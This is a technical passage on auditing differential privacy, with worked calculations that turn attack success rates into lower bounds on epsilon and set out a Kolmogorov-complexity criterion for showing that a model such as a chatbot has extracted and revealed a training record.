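2. Run the mechanism many times with the target and many times with the replacement, and count how often the attack answers "target" in each case.
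3. Allow for chance by taking a low estimate of the true-positive rate and a high estimate of the false-positive rate.
4. Put these estimates into the formula.

Suppose the attack outputs "target" in 300 of 1,000 runs with the target and in 10 of 1,000 runs without it. The first rate is 30 times the second, which gives an estimate for ε of ln 30, or about 3.4. At 95% confidence, the true-positive rate is at least 27% and the false-positive rate is at most 1.8%, so ε is at least about 2.7. If the developer had claimed ε = 2, the audit would be strong evidence of an error in the proof or the code.

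Reconstruction attacks can provide the evidence too. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues start from reconstruction advantage (RAD), which is the attack's success rate minus its rate when the mechanism used another record. If the secret is one of m equally likely values, the attacker has no specific knowledge of the target and δ = 0, a measured advantage of a implies

ε ≥ ln((1 + ma) / (1 − ma/(m − 1))).

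With 100 possible values and an advantage of 0.5, ε is at least 4.6. This bound holds for every mechanism. If the auditor knows which mechanism produced the outputs, that mechanism's exact formula for the highest possible advantage gives a more precise estimate of ε.

Guerra-Balboa and colleagues tested this approach in 2026 on locations in Porto (3,052 possible values) and Beijing (5,356), with about a million simulated reports for each setting. They audited generalised randomised response, optimal unary encoding, and subset selection, which reports a random set of values that is more likely to include the true one. For randomised response and subset selection, the estimates were almost equal to the true ε throughout the range. Estimates from an earlier tool, LDP Auditor, never exceeded about 12.25 for these two mechanisms.

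The earlier tool has this ceiling because it uses a confidence interval to allow for chance. Even if an attack raises no false alarms in a million runs, its actual false-positive rate could be around 5 in a million. The natural logarithm of 1 divided by that rate is 12.2, so a million runs can't establish a much larger ε. The new method has no such ceiling because it omits the confidence interval. Its estimates are more accurate on average, but an auditor can't say with 95% confidence that ε is at least as large as the estimate.

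The near-perfect agreement mainly confirms the formulas, because the researchers simulated mechanisms that worked correctly and inverted the exact formula for each one. An auditor testing software with an unknown bug would have to use the general formula instead.

The estimates for unary encoding were more accurate than the earlier tool's but less accurate than those for the other mechanisms. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues say the loss of accuracy occurs when ε is 9 or less, but their explanation, that the advantage levels off near one half, applies to large ε. With the Porto locations, their formula gives an advantage of 0.4992 at ε = 14 and 0.4996 at ε = 15. An estimate from a million reports has a sampling error of about 0.0005, which is too large to distinguish these two values.

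### What a gap between measured and proved ε may mean

If a proof gives ε = 8 and an audit gives 2, the attack may be weak, as the early attacks on DP-SGD were. The proof may also be loose, with the true ε well below 8, because the developer added up the privacy loss crudely. Or the attacker in the audit may have had less access than the proof allows. With DP-SGD, for instance, an auditor may see only the final model, while the proof allows the attacker to see every noisy gradient.

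An auditor can test the last explanation by giving the attack more access. If the measured ε rises towards 8 when the attack uses all the gradients, the mechanism can leak that much, and the lower figure applied only to attackers who can't see them. If it stays at 2, the attack may still be weak or the proof loose. The choice of records also matters, because ε covers the worst pair of neighbouring datasets and the audit may have used a pair that is harder to tell apart.

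Converting attack success to ε can also lose information. The table shows what an auditor with unlimited runs could conclude about optimal unary encoding using only formulas that hold for every mechanism. The true ε is 10, and there are 3,052 possible values.

| What the auditor measures | Result | Lower limit on ε |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage in checking a suspected value | 0.50 | 1.1 |
| Advantage in recovering the whole value | 0.47 | 7.9 |
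| How often a report has a 1 for value A and a 0 for value B, if the truth is A and if it is B | 50% and 0.0023% | 10 |

The first two rows already use the best possible attacks for their goals, so no other attack with the same goal would close the gap. For this mechanism, checking a suspected value can never establish an ε above 1.1, and recovering the whole value can never establish one above about 8. The last row reaches the true ε because it uses the ratio of two probabilities, which ε limits, instead of their difference.

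If a mechanism has a measured ε of 2 and an upper limit of 8, its developer can't advertise the 2 as a guarantee. The measurement proves only that the mechanism leaks at least that much to some adversary.

### When one output proves extraction

An audit requires many runs, but a researcher examining a commercial chatbot usually has only one finished model. An audit also measures how well an attacker can tell two datasets apart, which may be a poor measure of how well they can reconstruct the data. For example, the earlier mechanism publishes whether paired bits in each person's string are equal. With 1,000 people and 100-bit strings, anyone who already has a string can check whether it was in the data, with a false-alarm rate of about one in a trillion, but the output alone is not enough to reconstruct the strings. Kaplan and colleagues argue that fingerprinting-code attacks, a well-known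 family of attacks on published averages, likewise prove a leak of membership rather than of records. They also construct an algorithm that publishes accurate averages yet prevents extraction in some of the settings where those attacks work.

Researchers have often tried to show that a model contains a particular record by producing a program that takes the model as input and outputs the record. Cohen and colleagues point out that this proves nothing by itself, since the program could contain the record and ignore the model. Requiring the program to be shorter than the record doesn't solve the problem, because a program that prints "34" a thousand times is much shorter than its output and doesn't need a model.

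Their criterion uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string without any input. The programming language has to be a standard one, because someone could invent a language in which a single command prints the record. Let |A| be the length of the attack program, and let K be the length of the shortest program that produces an acceptable copy of the record without the model. The attack counts as extraction if |A| is much smaller than K, and its quality is

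1 − |A|/K.

Suppose a photograph has no description shorter than 400,000 bits, and a 4,000-bit program gets an image generator to reproduce it. The quality is 0.99. The program's length includes anything the attacker supplies, such as a caption or the opening words of a passage, so the attacker supplied at most 4,000 bits and nearly all the information in the photograph must have come from the model.

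K depends on how close a copy has to be. If an attacker gets two guesses at a string of random bits and one must match at least half of the bits, a very short program that guesses at random succeeds with probability at least 3/4, so success is not evidence of extraction. To match three quarters of the bits in nearly any 1,000-bit string, a program needs only about 190 bits, plus a fixed amount to generate a codebook. By rate–distortion theory, a codebook of about 2^190 strings contains a close enough match, and the 190 bits name the right entry. Cohen and colleagues state that a program needs about half as many bits as the string has, which would be 500 here and is too high. Judged against 500 bits, a 300-bit attack program would look like a partial success, although a shorter program could do as well without the model.

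Nobody can calculate K in general, so researchers compress the extracted text with tools such as zlib and check that the result is still much longer than the attack program. This is useful evidence but not proof, because a compression tool can miss a pattern. Cohen and colleagues show that this problem is unavoidable if secure pseudorandom generators exist. Such a generator could turn 100 random bits into 100 million bits that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. Suppose a model contains all but the last 10,000 bits of a string of this length, and an attack program supplies the rest. No efficient test can determine whether the string is truly random, in which case the attack is an almost perfect extraction, or came from the generator, in which case a program much shorter than the attack could have produced it without the model.

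The criterion works best for long records. It can't confirm that a model revealed one person's nine-digit identity number, however harmful the leak, because a one-line program can contain the number itself, and a program that queries the model is unlikely to be much shorter. It could confirm the extraction of 1,000 such numbers by a single short program.

A high-quality extraction may also be harmless. A chatbot that recites the Bible has certainly stored it, and the Bible has no short description, but it appears in so many training documents that reciting it exposes nobody. Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest counting only strings that occur in a few training records. One study found such strings by generating many samples from GPT-2 and ranking them partly by how well they compressed.
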